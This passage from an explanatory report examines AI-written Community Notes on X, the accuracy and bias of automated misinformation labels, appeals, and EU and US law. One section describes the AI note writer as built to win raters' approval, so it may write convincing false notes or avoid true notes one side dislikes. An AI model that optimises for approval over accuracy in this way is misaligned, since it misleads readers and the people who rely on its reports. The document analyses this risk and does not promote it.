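Raters liked and disliked similar things in the two evaluations. Comparing notes on the same posts, Li and Bakker found that raters were more likely to credit AI notes than human notes with good sources (58.2% against 51.2%) and less likely to call them biased or argumentative. AI notes cited Reuters in 7.7% of cases, compared with 1.6% for human notes, while human writers were much more likely to cite other posts on X.

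The most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need one. In R Street's data, raters gave this reason in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings on AI notes and 42.4% of those on human notes. One AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from, under a post that was only a joke. Notes from Li and Bakker's AI writer were also longer than human notes and written at a tenth-grade reading level, more than two grades higher. The reading level may matter to readers as well as raters, since Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell more when a note used simple language.

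The timing problem has eased since these studies. With the XXL feed, a tenth of posts reach AI writers within nine minutes of publication, and the Community Writer now often proposes a note before anyone else. Repeating Li and Bakker's comparison today would probably show a smaller ratings disadvantage for AI-written notes, or none.

### Who runs the AI writers?

Independent developers ran the first AI writers. One of them, nathanpmyoung, reported in *World's First AI Community Note* that people had seen his project's notes over 700,000 times in three weeks. In autumn 2025, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that an AI account called "zesty walnut grackle" already had more helpful notes than any person. Of its 1,143 notes, 174 were helpful, compared with 105 of 443 for the leading human contributor.

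In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes. Indicator described the people behind them as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. In October, DiResta (2026) reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme.

DiResta's account fits the later evidence better. Miller and colleagues say that the Community Writer uses several accounts, and their figure of 52% covers the month after Indicator's count. Unless X's share changed enormously within weeks, most of the leading accounts in May must have been X's too. The accounts' aliases don't identify their owners, which would explain the mistake. R Street, using data up to March, also described the operators as unknown.

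Community Notes has always depended on a minority of its writers. An earlier analysis in Indicator found that in 2024 the top 1% of writers wrote almost a third of the helpful notes, and the top 7.5% wrote half. The number of people writing notes each month was already falling in 2025. One company now writes half of the notes, and it also owns the platform, sets the quotas and decides what goes into the feeds.

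X's main defence is that raters still decide what appears. The Community Writer gets no special access, and SpaceXAI has published its code, so anyone can examine its instructions or run a copy. Keith Coleman, a vice president at X, told Indicator that the growing number of visible AI notes shows that people value them. This argument is weaker because the number also grows when software proposes more notes.

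Raters can reject bad notes, but they only rate notes that have been proposed, so it would be hard to notice if the Community Writer tended to pass over certain kinds of false post. Human writers would fill some of the gap. R Street also warns that a few large operators could introduce a consistent slant, and that users would see fewer notes if one of them stopped. Losing the Community Writer would now remove about half of new visible notes, at least until other writers covered the same posts.

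Competitors may also be unable to build their own equivalent of CN Grok, because X forbids outside developers to use its content to train or fine-tune foundation models.

### Most false election posts still had no note

In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, looked for X posts containing false claims about the US midterm elections. Only 13 had a visible note, and 93.1% of the false claims went unflagged, which implies a sample of about 190 posts, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). At least four of the false claims came from Elon Musk, X's owner, and none of those posts had a note.

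NewsGuard chose the claims, and election rumours are an especially hard test, so the figure doesn't apply to all misinformation on X. But notes are often missing on other subjects too. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never get a visible note.

A proposed note can fail because too few people rate it or because its raters disagree. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes stuck at "Needs More Ratings" had fewer than ten ratings. The other 46% had at least ten but still had no verdict. AI writers can't solve the first problem by writing more, because extra notes compete for the same volunteer raters. The Community Writer's deletion model helps by saving ratings for notes that have a chance of appearing. *Needs More Ratings* suggests changing how X selects notes, so that more of the good notes already written appear.

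Disagreement is harder to fix. DiResta, who has studied rumours over several election cycles, describes a claim that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. It began with screenshots of the Associated Press's results page, taken while the agency was updating the numbers. The agency, the governor and law enforcement all disputed it, and fact-checkers quickly published articles. People and AI writers proposed notes, but none reached helpful status.

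The formula explains why accuracy didn't help. Suppose ten left-leaning raters approve an accurate note about the count and ten right-leaning raters reject it. With the same baseline as before, the note scores 0.10, the same as the note that called the post "scaremongering". The algorithm can't distinguish a fair correction that one side dislikes from a partisan insult. X could show more notes by lowering the threshold, but it would also publish more insults.

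AI notes seem to get past this obstacle more often than human ones. In R Street's data, 15.8% of AI notes on politics reached helpful status, compared with 5.7% of human ones. But R Street sorted notes into topics by keyword, and the AI and human writers were again covering different posts. AI notes on politics also did worse than AI notes overall, 18.0% of which reached helpful status.

An AI writer may also be unable to get the evidence it needs for a correction. DiResta built one for election claims and found that state and local government websites often block automated visitors. Officials sometimes explain an incident only on Facebook or X, where her software may not be able to read it. The software then has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the information elsewhere. This is a particular problem on election day, when officials are too busy to answer every rumour, and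 some rumours turn out to be true.

AI writers, like human ones, rely on professional journalists and fact-checkers, and R Street found that they often cite Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and PolitiFact. The fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) thought community systems could cover more claims than they themselves can and spot new ones early, but complained of uneven quality, possible bias and slow publication.

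### Writing for the raters

SpaceXAI designed nearly every stage of the Community Writer to win raters' approval. The post model favours posts on which a note is likely to succeed, CN Grok was trained on notes that people liked, and two of the rejectors screen for drafts that raters would turn down. The deletion model then removes most of the notes for which these predictions were wrong.

This is reasonable only when approval is a good guide to accuracy. A note can be false and still appeal to both sides, perhaps because it repeats a common misconception. Software trained on ratings will also learn to avoid writing notes that are true but unwelcome to one side.

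X's quotas push other AI writers in the same direction. Suppose an AI writer publishes 2,000 notes in two weeks and 400 reach helpful status, with none rejected. Its hit rate is 20%, and it can submit 500 notes a day. If it also publishes 1,000 notes on partisan election rumours and only 20 succeed, its hit rate drops to 14% and its limit to 170 a day. An operator who wants to keep publishing has good reason to avoid election rumours, even though corrections may matter most there.

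The strongest evidence that approved notes tend to be accurate comes from before AI writers joined. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that examined Community Notes on COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. People wrote those notes, whereas an AI trained on thousands of past verdicts about which notes are helpful might write a convincing one even when its facts are wrong.

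Li and Bakker's data give some reassurance. When raters criticised a note, they marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% against 22.6%, a difference that could be chance). CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that raters also turned down an AI draft that wrongly dated a video of the No Kings protests, though screenshots of the draft spread anyway. But both cases depend on raters noticing errors. To find the mistakes that raters miss, X would need people outside the rating system to check a random sample of published notes.

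## How often are automated labels wrong, and what can a mislabelled author do?

Suppose labelling software checks 100,000 posts, of which 2% are misleading. It catches 90% of the misleading posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That produces 1,800 correct labels and 4,900 wrong ones, so 27% of the labels are correct. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest instead, and still caught 90% of the misleading posts, there would be 98 wrong labels and 95% of the labels would be correct.

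Accuracy, the share of all posts that the software sorts correctly, does not show the difference. The first version is 94.9% accurate, but a program that never labelled anything would be 98% accurate.

### Why test scores look better than real labels

Developers often test a classifier on a balanced set, in which half the posts are misleading, because a random sample would contain very few misleading posts. The version with the 5% false positive rate would do well on a balanced set of 2,000 posts, correctly labelling 900 of the 1,000 misleading posts and wrongly labelling 50 of the 1,000 sound ones.

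Software in live use can also receive a fairly even mix of true and false posts if it checks only those that people already doubt. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied 29,294 posts on X that users had asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, to check in January and February 2026. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of them, rating 51.4% of those true and the rest false.

| Posts the software checks | Share misleading | False positive rate | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Precision |
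|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set of 2,000 | 50% | 5% | 900 | 50 | 95% |
| 100,000 from the whole feed | 2% | 5% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 100,000 from the whole feed | 2% | 0.1% | 1,800 | 98 | 95% |
| 100,000 that users have questioned | 49% | 5% | About 43,700 | About 2,600 | 94% |

Software that does badly on the whole feed could therefore do well on posts that people have questioned, which are the ones X's AI note writers work on. The last row is probably optimistic, because posts people argue about are harder to judge than ordinary ones such as holiday photos.

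A small test can't confirm a very low false positive rate. If software makes no mistakes on 1,000 sound posts, its true false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. Across the whole feed, that rate would produce 294 wrong labels instead of 98, and 86% of all labels would be correct.

Horne, in *Is Automated Content Moderation Going to Solve Our Misinformation Problems?*, gives another reason to distrust test scores. Researchers often leave out examples they are unsure how to classify, so the test lacks the hardest cases. They also usually draw the training and test examples from the same collection, so the score doesn't show how much worse a classifier does on unfamiliar material, such as British news after training on American news.

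### Mistakes that platforms have made

Platforms are far more willing to publish how many posts they label than how often those labels are wrong, so most of what outsiders know about the errors comes from individual incidents.

In June 2020, a few keywords could trigger Twitter's 5G label. Gizmodo Australia found the label on many sarcastic tweets about 5G and COVID-19, while the software missed some tweets by people who clearly believed the theory linking them. Twitter told Business Insider that the errors came from an algorithm that prioritised labelling 5G tweets immediately. Wasim Ahmed, a social media researcher, warned that the mistaken labels could draw more attention to the theory. Users also began posting the keywords on purpose to make the label appear, a joke that Digital Trends thought damaged the label's reputation.

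In August 2022, Twitter flagged dozens of factual tweets about COVID-19 as misinformation within about a week, according to GigaLaw's *Twitter Mistakenly Labeled Factual Information About Covid-19 as False*. It also suspended some of the doctors, scientists and patient advocates who had posted warnings about the illness. Twitter later removed many of the labels and restored the accounts. Few tweets were affected, but the case shows that a wrong label can lead to suspension when the platform also counts it against the author's account.

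Labelling posts by topic produces many errors. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) cites an analysis of COVID-19 warnings on TikTok in which 37.3% of the videos that researchers examined by hand were benign but had a warning, and another 7.7% were harmful or misleading but had none. Some viewers may have taken the warning as an accusation of lying, although TikTok could reply that it only pointed to information about the pandemic.

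On Facebook, the usual problem is a verdict attached to a post that doesn't deserve it. In 2018 the company warned the Babylon Bee, an American satirical site, that it could lose reach and advertising income because a fact-checker had rated one of its stories false. The story was a joke that CNN had bought an industrial washing machine to "spin" the news, and Facebook later apologised. Matching can spread such a mistake to every copy of a post, and it can also label rebuttals, as in the stroke example.

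*Reduce, Remove, See Why*, a proposal from the fact-checkers at Lead Stories, argues that a better design would ease frustration over labels "erroneously applied by automated matching". The proposal is also meant to reduce the abuse that fact-checkers receive over labels. Readers see a fact-checker's name on the notice and have no reason to suspect that the fact-checker never saw the post.

Meta's "Made with AI" label went wrong for another reason. The software read the tags in image files correctly, but the label's wording suggested much more than the tags meant. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* reports tests in which removing a "tiny speck" from a real photograph with Photoshop's generative fill triggered the label.

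Software can also miss most of the content that AI-origin labels are meant to identify. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded AI-made content with standard identifying tags to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and the platforms labelled only 61% of it. The platforms had labelled 33% of the posts found on their sites that experts identified as deepfakes on sensitive subjects.

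#### The draft that escaped

The rejected AI draft mentioned earlier gave 2017 as the date of an MSNBC clip that showed large crowds at the No Kings protest in Boston in October 2025. CJR reports that Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on screenshots of the draft, and that people accused MSNBC of manipulating its coverage. NewsGuard and the BBC confirmed that the footage was from the October protest. The AI writer eventually acknowledged the error.

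Rating is meant to catch this kind of mistake, and it did stop the note from appearing under the clip. But many contributors can see a draft, and a screenshot of it no longer shows that it is provisional, so people may share it as though X had endorsed it.

CJR found other errors that seem to come from outdated knowledge. One AI writer placed an incident from September 2025 after the end of Donald Trump's presidency, and another called him a private citizen. Raters rejected both notes. Readers can easily spot such errors, unlike a wrong date on a crowd video.

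### How accurate are language models at checking posts?

Users on X can tag Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok answers with a public reply, not a label, and nobody approves it first. These replies are therefore the best large-scale evidence of how AI-generated labels might perform without human raters.

Wack and Warren report the latest results from a research team led by Thomas Renault, which hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok-3, a 2025 model, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

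An earlier version of this research, *@Grok Is This True?*, used 100 posts and found a wider gap:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok's replies on X with fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity's replies on X with fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |

Perplexity, a rival chatbot, also answered questions on X. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through its API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the Grok bot on X did, and not significantly less often than fact-checkers agreed with one another.

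Individual fact-checkers and Grok could both be considerably more reliable than the 59% agreement rate suggests. For example, if there were three possible verdicts, and two fact-checkers each independently picked the right one 75% of the time and were otherwise equally likely to pick either wrong one, they would agree on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or about 59% of posts. On these posts, Grok-3 agreed with professionals about as often as they agreed with one another, but the professionals agreed too little for the test to detect small differences in accuracy.

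On a sample of 600 questions, Wack and Warren checked Grok against a Perplexity model with web search. Where Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This is weaker evidence than a check by people, because the two models search much of the same web and may share some mistakes.

*Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by the fact-checking company Lenz, tested five leading models on 1,000 user-submitted claims. At least one model dissented on 63% of them. Each model may dissent much less often than that, since five models that each independently gave the usual answer 82% of the time would all agree on only 37% of claims. Still, if a platform had used one of these models to write labels, the verdict on many posts would have depended on which model it chose.

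Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers score verdicts. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which GPT-3 matched PolitiFact on nearly 70% of claims when the only answers were true and false. On PolitiFact's six-point scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% on claims rated "True" to 47% on those rated "Mostly True". Much of that gap may come from near misses, such as "Half True" for "Mostly True". A near miss matters little to someone deciding whether to believe a post, but it could matter a lot to the author if the platform demotes posts labelled "false" but not those labelled "partly false".

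Grok's answers also often give readers little to check. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% included a named source or a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave only a verdict.

### Where language models go wrong

Indicator suggests that Grok's verdicts may be "more right than wrong at scale", but strongly advises against relying on Grok for a single post about fast-moving news or a picture from a conflict.

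#### Breaking news

In June 2025, when Israel and Iran were exchanging strikes, an AI-made video that supposedly showed a destroyed airport in Tel Aviv drew over 6.8 million views. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok's replies under the video. Users tagged Grok 353 times and it answered 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of its replies treated the video as showing real damage in Tel Aviv. Grok sometimes contradicted itself within the same minute, and other replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran.

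Grok's replies improved after the note appeared. They cited it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though some replies still called the video real. This shows how much Grok relied on someone else checking the video first. AI note writers now use Grok to research notes, so a Grok reply that cites a note may be repeating Grok's own earlier finding.

Grok did much better when it did not give a verdict. A post claimed that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel, and Grok consistently replied, in more than 170 responses, that it could not verify this.

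From February 2026, reporters at the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact tested newer models. Just before publishing each fact-check, they put a neutral question about the claim to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Gemini. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Full Fact doesn't say how many answers were correct, so the error rate can't be calculated. The test also covered only claims that fact-checkers had thought worth investigating.

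The companies dispute how much the test shows about ordinary use. OpenAI objected that Full Fact used OpenAI's software interface instead of the ChatGPT app, and supplied links to posts instead of the images. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the claims when the company retested them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, by which time the fact-checks were available to search. The objection about links is stronger, though a labelling system that can't open an image would have the same problem.

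#### Missing context

Many of the errors found in both investigations involved fake images or videos of real events. Arsonists did attack Jewish charity ambulances in London in March 2026, but the image of the burning ambulances that Full Fact asked about was AI-made, and Grok wrongly identified it as genuine. DFRLab found that Grok relied on accurate news reports of strikes on Israel to conclude that an AI-made video of collapsing buildings was real. Reliable reports that an event happened don't establish that a particular video shows it, so a text-only search is likely to approve a fake image or video of a real event.

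A model can also correctly flag a post as misleading but give the wrong reason. Footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was circulating with a false caption, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly classified the footage as AI-generated. It repeated the error after Full Fact published the correct explanation. Someone who knew the footage was real would have good reason to reject a label like that, and might then believe the caption.

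The wording of a post can also cause labelling errors. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports an audit of how six commercial chatbots handled emerging news. Their accuracy differed greatly between regions and fell sharply when users worded their questions imperfectly. Labelling software may have the same problem, because it has to work from the post, and a misleading post is a very imperfect prompt.

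#### Sources that software can't open

When professional fact-checks are available, Grok uses them heavily. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), Grok's references to Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, rose from 3 on the day before the war with Iran began to 147 on its first day and 214 on the next. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had cited Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages, often about footage of the bombed school in Minab.

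Chatbots may not have access to other fact-checks. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI systems, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did. An organisation may have good commercial reasons to block crawlers, but chatbots then can't use its work to correct their errors.

Official sources are at least as important during elections. In 2020 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran a website, Rumor Control, that quickly explained viral claims, such as the claim that marker pens spoiled ballots. DiResta remembers it as highly useful, but her own AI writer has trouble reading official sites.

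Software that has to answer within a minute will often do so before the evidence exists, which leaves it even fewer sources to consult. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok's median reply came 59 seconds after the question, while the median visible Community Note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question about the post.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

Every error rate depends on somebody's judgement of which posts deserve a label. Horne points out that people who build classifiers assume every post has one correct answer, which someone can know and write down. The modest agreement among Renault's professionals suggests that this assumption is often wrong.

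Wack and Warren's data include both Grok's verdict and the notes on the same posts, which allows a rough comparison of the two standards. X showed a note calling the post misleading on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false (about 650) and 1.6% of those it judged true (about 160). Roughly one visible note in five was therefore on a post that Grok considered accurate. In 37.4% of these cases, the note only added context or corrected a detail. In the rest, about one visible note in eight, either Grok or the raters were probably wrong, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

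Raters were only somewhat more likely to call a note helpful when Grok classified the criticised post as false. Those notes received "helpful" in 54.7% of ratings, compared with 47.8% for notes criticising posts that Grok classified as true. A high helpfulness score is therefore some evidence that a note is accurate, but a poor substitute for checking.

X's contributors can also write notes saying that a post is *not* misleading, but X will not display them under the post, however well raters score them. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. Raters gave them "helpful" ratings more often than they did critical notes (60.6% against 50.0%), but X displayed none. A note calling a true post false can therefore appear without any note defending the post.

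### Appealing against a label

An author's options depend on who made the decision. Where Meta still uses fact-checkers, authors can correct the post or dispute the rating, and disputes go to the fact-checking organisation, not to Meta. This makes sense if the fact-checker misjudged the claim, but it works less well when the software put a correct rating on the wrong post. Whoever wrote the stroke rebuttal described earlier, for example, agrees with the fact-check that the needle treatment doesn't work.

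Correcting the decision on one post may also leave the cause of the error in place. In 2022 the Oversight Board described a cartoon criticising the Colombian police that Meta had mistakenly added to a bank of banned images, after which software removed copies of it. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board. Although this case involved removal, labels applied by matching work the same way. A platform that receives many successful appeals against one match should correct the stored verdict or the matching rule, and remove the label from the other copies without waiting for their authors to complain.

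On X, the author of a post with a note can request additional review, which asks more contributors to rate the note. Supporters can write a "not misleading" note, which raters will see but the public won't. If the ratings change, the original note can disappear. But no editor considers the author's evidence, and extra ratings won't remove a note that both sides wrongly find helpful. Meta's version of Community Notes doesn't let authors appeal at all.

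Sekwenz, writing about AI-origin labels, argues that platforms should explain each label, let authors supply evidence about the context, and provide a way to correct mistakes. A satirist would need to supply such evidence, because the joke is obvious only to someone who knows where it was published.

### Does EU law cover a bare label?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies to give the people affected a "clear and specific statement of reasons" for any restriction of a post's visibility imposed because the post is illegal or breaks the platform's terms (Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). This covers restrictions including removal, disabling access and demotion.

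If Meta labels a post and also demotes it, the demotion fits the first part of the rule. A label alone is harder to fit under the rule, because the article doesn't mention labels and a label leaves the post fully visible. But the word "including" leaves the article's list open, and the European Commission seems to read it broadly. Platforms have to send their statements of reasons to a public database, and the Commission's technical guide to it, *API and Schema*, lists "Labelled content" as a type of visibility restriction alongside removal and demotion. Platforms must also state on the form whether software detected the post and whether software made the decision.

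Platforms do use the category. Sekwenz counted about 1.42 million statements for labelled content among the 153 million that platforms had filed about synthetic media by late April 2026. These statements concern AI-made material, not misinformation labels as such. The form is only an administrative tool, and a court could read Article 17 more narrowly.

The second condition may be the bigger obstacle. Under Meta's "remove, reduce, inform" policy, most misinformation breaks no rule, so the company could argue that labels and demotions don't punish a breach of its terms. The author could answer that the fact-checking policy is itself one of the terms on which Meta offers the service. The author would have an even weaker case against a Community Note, because other users propose and rate it without anyone deciding that the post broke a rule.

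| Action on the post | Does the author have a right to reasons? |
|---|---|
| Demotion for breaking the terms | Yes, Article 17 names it |
| Click-through cover | Probably, if the platform relies on its terms, because the cover restricts what people see |
| Notice under a visible post | Uncertain, though the Commission's form has a category for it |
| Community Note | Probably not, unless it triggers a penalty |

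The penalties that come with a label may matter more than the label itself. Elon Musk announced in October 2023 that posts corrected by a note would earn no share of X's advertising revenue. The Commission's database also covers restrictions on payments. An author who lost income might therefore have a better claim than one who was only embarrassed.

The DSA also requires platforms to let users contest the decisions it covers and to involve staff in deciding complaints. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 6% of global revenue. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not let people add explanations or evidence to their appeals. This restriction would make an appeal nearly useless to an author whose post was a joke or a rebuttal.

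Rijsbosch and colleagues note that neither the EU's Digital Services Act nor the public guidance on it specifies how platforms should handle the risk of mislabelling AI-made content.

### Suing in the United States

American authors have sued over labels and generally lost. The conservative commentator Candace Owens sued Lead Stories and USA Today over fact-checks that had cost her advertising income on Facebook, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of her case in 2022. Children's Health Defense, a group critical of vaccines, argued that Meta had violated its right to free speech. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2024 because Meta is a private company and the First Amendment restrains the government.

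The journalist John Stossel's case comes closest to a matching error. Facebook labelled his video about forest fires "missing context" and linked to a fact-check of a claim he said he had never made. Meta argued in court that its labels were "protected opinion", and a federal judge in California dismissed the suit in October 2022. That defence is awkward for a company that presents its labels as the result of checking facts. It would also be harder to use for a label that flatly stated that a named person had faked a video.

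Most wrong labels would not be defamatory. Defamation requires a false statement that damages someone's reputation, and a note saying that a needle doesn't cure strokes makes no allegation about the person who posted. The Boston draft comes closer to defamation because it implied that MSNBC had passed off old footage as new.

If a label defames someone, the platform's liability depends partly on who wrote it. Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from most claims over users' posts, covers information "provided by another information content provider". X can invoke it for notes written by volunteers or by outside developers' software. Its position is weaker for Grok's replies and for notes from the Community Writer, which X's own company runs. Raters' approval determines whether a note appears but doesn't change who wrote it. A platform that calls a label its own speech gains First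 Amendment protection but thereby gives up much of its Section 230 protection.

Courts have only begun to consider statements by chatbots. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters faced an embezzlement claim. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and the journalist hadn't believed the answer. A platform would have a weaker defence for a false label, because the label appears in public and readers have good reason to think the platform endorses it.

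## Are automated labels biased?

People who call labels biased may mean any of three things:

- unequal labelling: a platform labels one group's posts more often than another's
- unequal errors: a platform wrongly labels one group's sound posts more often
- unequal coverage: nobody checks posts on some topics or in some languages

Most complaints start from unequal labelling, because outsiders can count labels. But it doesn't prove unequal errors.

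### Why counting labels isn't enough

Suppose two groups each write 10,000 posts. In Group A 1% of the posts are misleading, and in Group B 4% are. The same software checks both groups' posts, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 100 | 400 |
| Correct labels | 90 | 360 |
| Wrong labels | 99 | 96 |
| Share of all posts labelled | 1.9% | 4.6% |
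| Share of sound posts labelled | 1% | 1% |
| Share of labels that are wrong | 52% | 21% |

Group B could complain that it gets 2.4 times as many labels as Group A, and Group A could complain that more than half of its labels are wrong. Both would be right, even though the software treats the groups identically and a post that isn't misleading has the same chance of being labeled whoever wrote it.

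A platform could even out the results only by treating the groups differently. To make Group A's labels as reliable as Group B's without missing more misleading posts, it would have to cut Group A's false positive rate to about 0.24%. To give both groups the same number of labels, it could raise Group A's false positive rate to 3.7%, but it would then wrongly label 366 posts instead of 99.

Biased software could also produce the same label counts. Suppose only 1% of the posts in each group are misleading, but the software wrongly labels 3.7% of Group B's other posts and 1% of Group A's. It again labels 189 posts from Group A and 456 from Group B, but now 80% of Group B's labels are wrong instead of 21%. The only way to find this out is to read the labelled posts.

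### Do Republicans get more labels?

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who run X and Meta, have said that professional fact-checkers are biased against Republicans. The best-known evidence of unequal treatment concerns suspensions. *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a study of 9,000 Twitter users, half of whom had shared a Trump hashtag in October 2020 and half a Biden hashtag. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

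The Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites. Eight fact-checkers rated the quality of 60 sites, and because critics might distrust fact-checkers, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. Both sets of ratings showed the same fourfold gap.

A neutral rule against sharing unreliable news would therefore have affected Trump supporters more. This doesn't show that Twitter's rules were neutral, and the researchers say their data can't rule out bias. A link is also only a rough guide to whether a post is misleading, and most posts contain no link.

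Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 English-language Community Notes from January 2023 to June 2024 and inferred the party of each post's author, mainly from the accounts the author followed.

| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Proposed notes that became visible | 10.4% | 6.8% |
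| Share of visible notes | 69.8% | 30.2% |

Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many visible notes as Democrats' posts. The gap was widest on health, where Republicans wrote 81.9% of the posts with visible notes, and narrowest on the economy, at 63.7%. The ratio depends on how the researchers identify users' parties. It was 1.7 with one of their two methods based only on social connections and 2.1 with the other.

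Posting volume doesn't explain why Republicans got more notes. In a random sample of 474,394 posts containing the word "the", Democrats had written more than Republicans, even after Musk bought Twitter.

#### Who rates the notes?

Republicans' posts received 60% of proposed notes and 70% of visible ones. If the gap between the parties arose because Democrats were over-represented among contributors and picked on Republicans' posts, it should have narrowed at the rating stage, where a note needs approval from raters who usually disagree. Contributors do use notes to argue with politicians, but rating should remove many of these notes. For example, contributors proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 became visible.

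This argument relies on the rating stage working as intended. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20% of raters give 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters are more politically polarised than the rest. When they ran X's own scoring code with different sets of raters, whether a note appeared often depended on a few dozen very active people. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from simulated ratings, finding that the algorithm's results changed a lot when raters marked down notes that went against their politics.

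An unstable system doesn't necessarily favour one party, though. The active raters could explain the gap only if they blocked good notes on Democrats' posts much more often than on Republicans' posts. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) provides some evidence against this. It found that citing a biased left-leaning source lowered a note's rated helpfulness by 3.80%, while citing an equally biased right-leaning source lowered it by 1.54%. Raters who simply favoured the left would probably have penalised the right-leaning source more.

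#### Which posts do contributors notice?

Contributors choose which posts to write about, and they may look harder at one political side. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 98,685 English-language posts on which at least five users had asked for a note. Posts by Republicans were more likely to get a note than posts by Democrats, after accounting for topic and how misleading GPT-4.1 judged each post to be. Contributors may have paid more attention to Republicans or spotted problems that GPT-4.1 missed.

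Nudo and colleagues found that raters also return to notes on the same authors far more often than chance would explain, and that the most active raters do this the most.

Renault and colleagues' random sample doesn't settle the question either, because it counts posts rather than views. If X showed Republicans' posts to more people, more contributors would see those posts and add notes to them, even if both parties were equally accurate.

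Wrong notes probably explain little of the gap. In the study of vaccine notes mentioned earlier, 97% of the notes were entirely accurate. If that figure held for every subject, about 590 of Renault and colleagues' 19,569 visible notes would be wrong. Even if all 590 were on Republicans' posts, removing them would lower the ratio only from 2.3 to 2.2.

The more plausible source of bias is misleading posts by Democrats that nobody corrected. The two parties could have shared equally many misleading posts only if contributors caught Democrats' less than half as often as Republicans'. The checks so far show no sign of a gap that large, but nobody has measured the gap.

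These notes all predate the AI note writers, whose choice of posts depends on users' requests. *@Grok Is This True?*, which covers about 1.67 million fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity, reports that users from both parties were more likely to ask about Republicans' posts. Both chatbots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often.

### Do language models have a political slant?

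The chatbots' verdicts could reflect what Republicans post or a slant in the models. Agreement between two models is weak evidence against a slant, since they learn from much of the same text. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts both had checked, and opposite ratings to 13.6%.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) summarises many studies that found a mild to strong left-leaning bias in most leading models, especially on highly polarised topics. Some of these studies are hard to replicate, and others found that a model's leaning changes with the subject. Many also tested opinions, but a model that prefers higher taxes could still report the tax rate correctly.

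For labels, it is more useful to look at the steps of a fact-check and ask where a slant could get in.

#### Choosing sources

DeVerna and colleagues examined the websites that two GPT models with web search cited when they checked PolitiFact claims. The sources tended to be highly reliable and to lean left, even after the researchers excluded PolitiFact.

"Left-leaning" here describes a site's audience. The researchers scored each site from −1 to +1 according to whether Democrats or Republicans shared it on Twitter, so a neutral site shared mostly by Democrats gets a negative score. DeVerna and colleagues offer two explanations. The model or its search engine may be biased toward left-leaning sites, or reliable sites may happen to have more Democratic readers. Either way, a Republican who sees the citations may trust the label less.

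An operator can try to correct for this. Li and Bakker instructed their AI writer to look for sources from across the political spectrum.

#### Adding details

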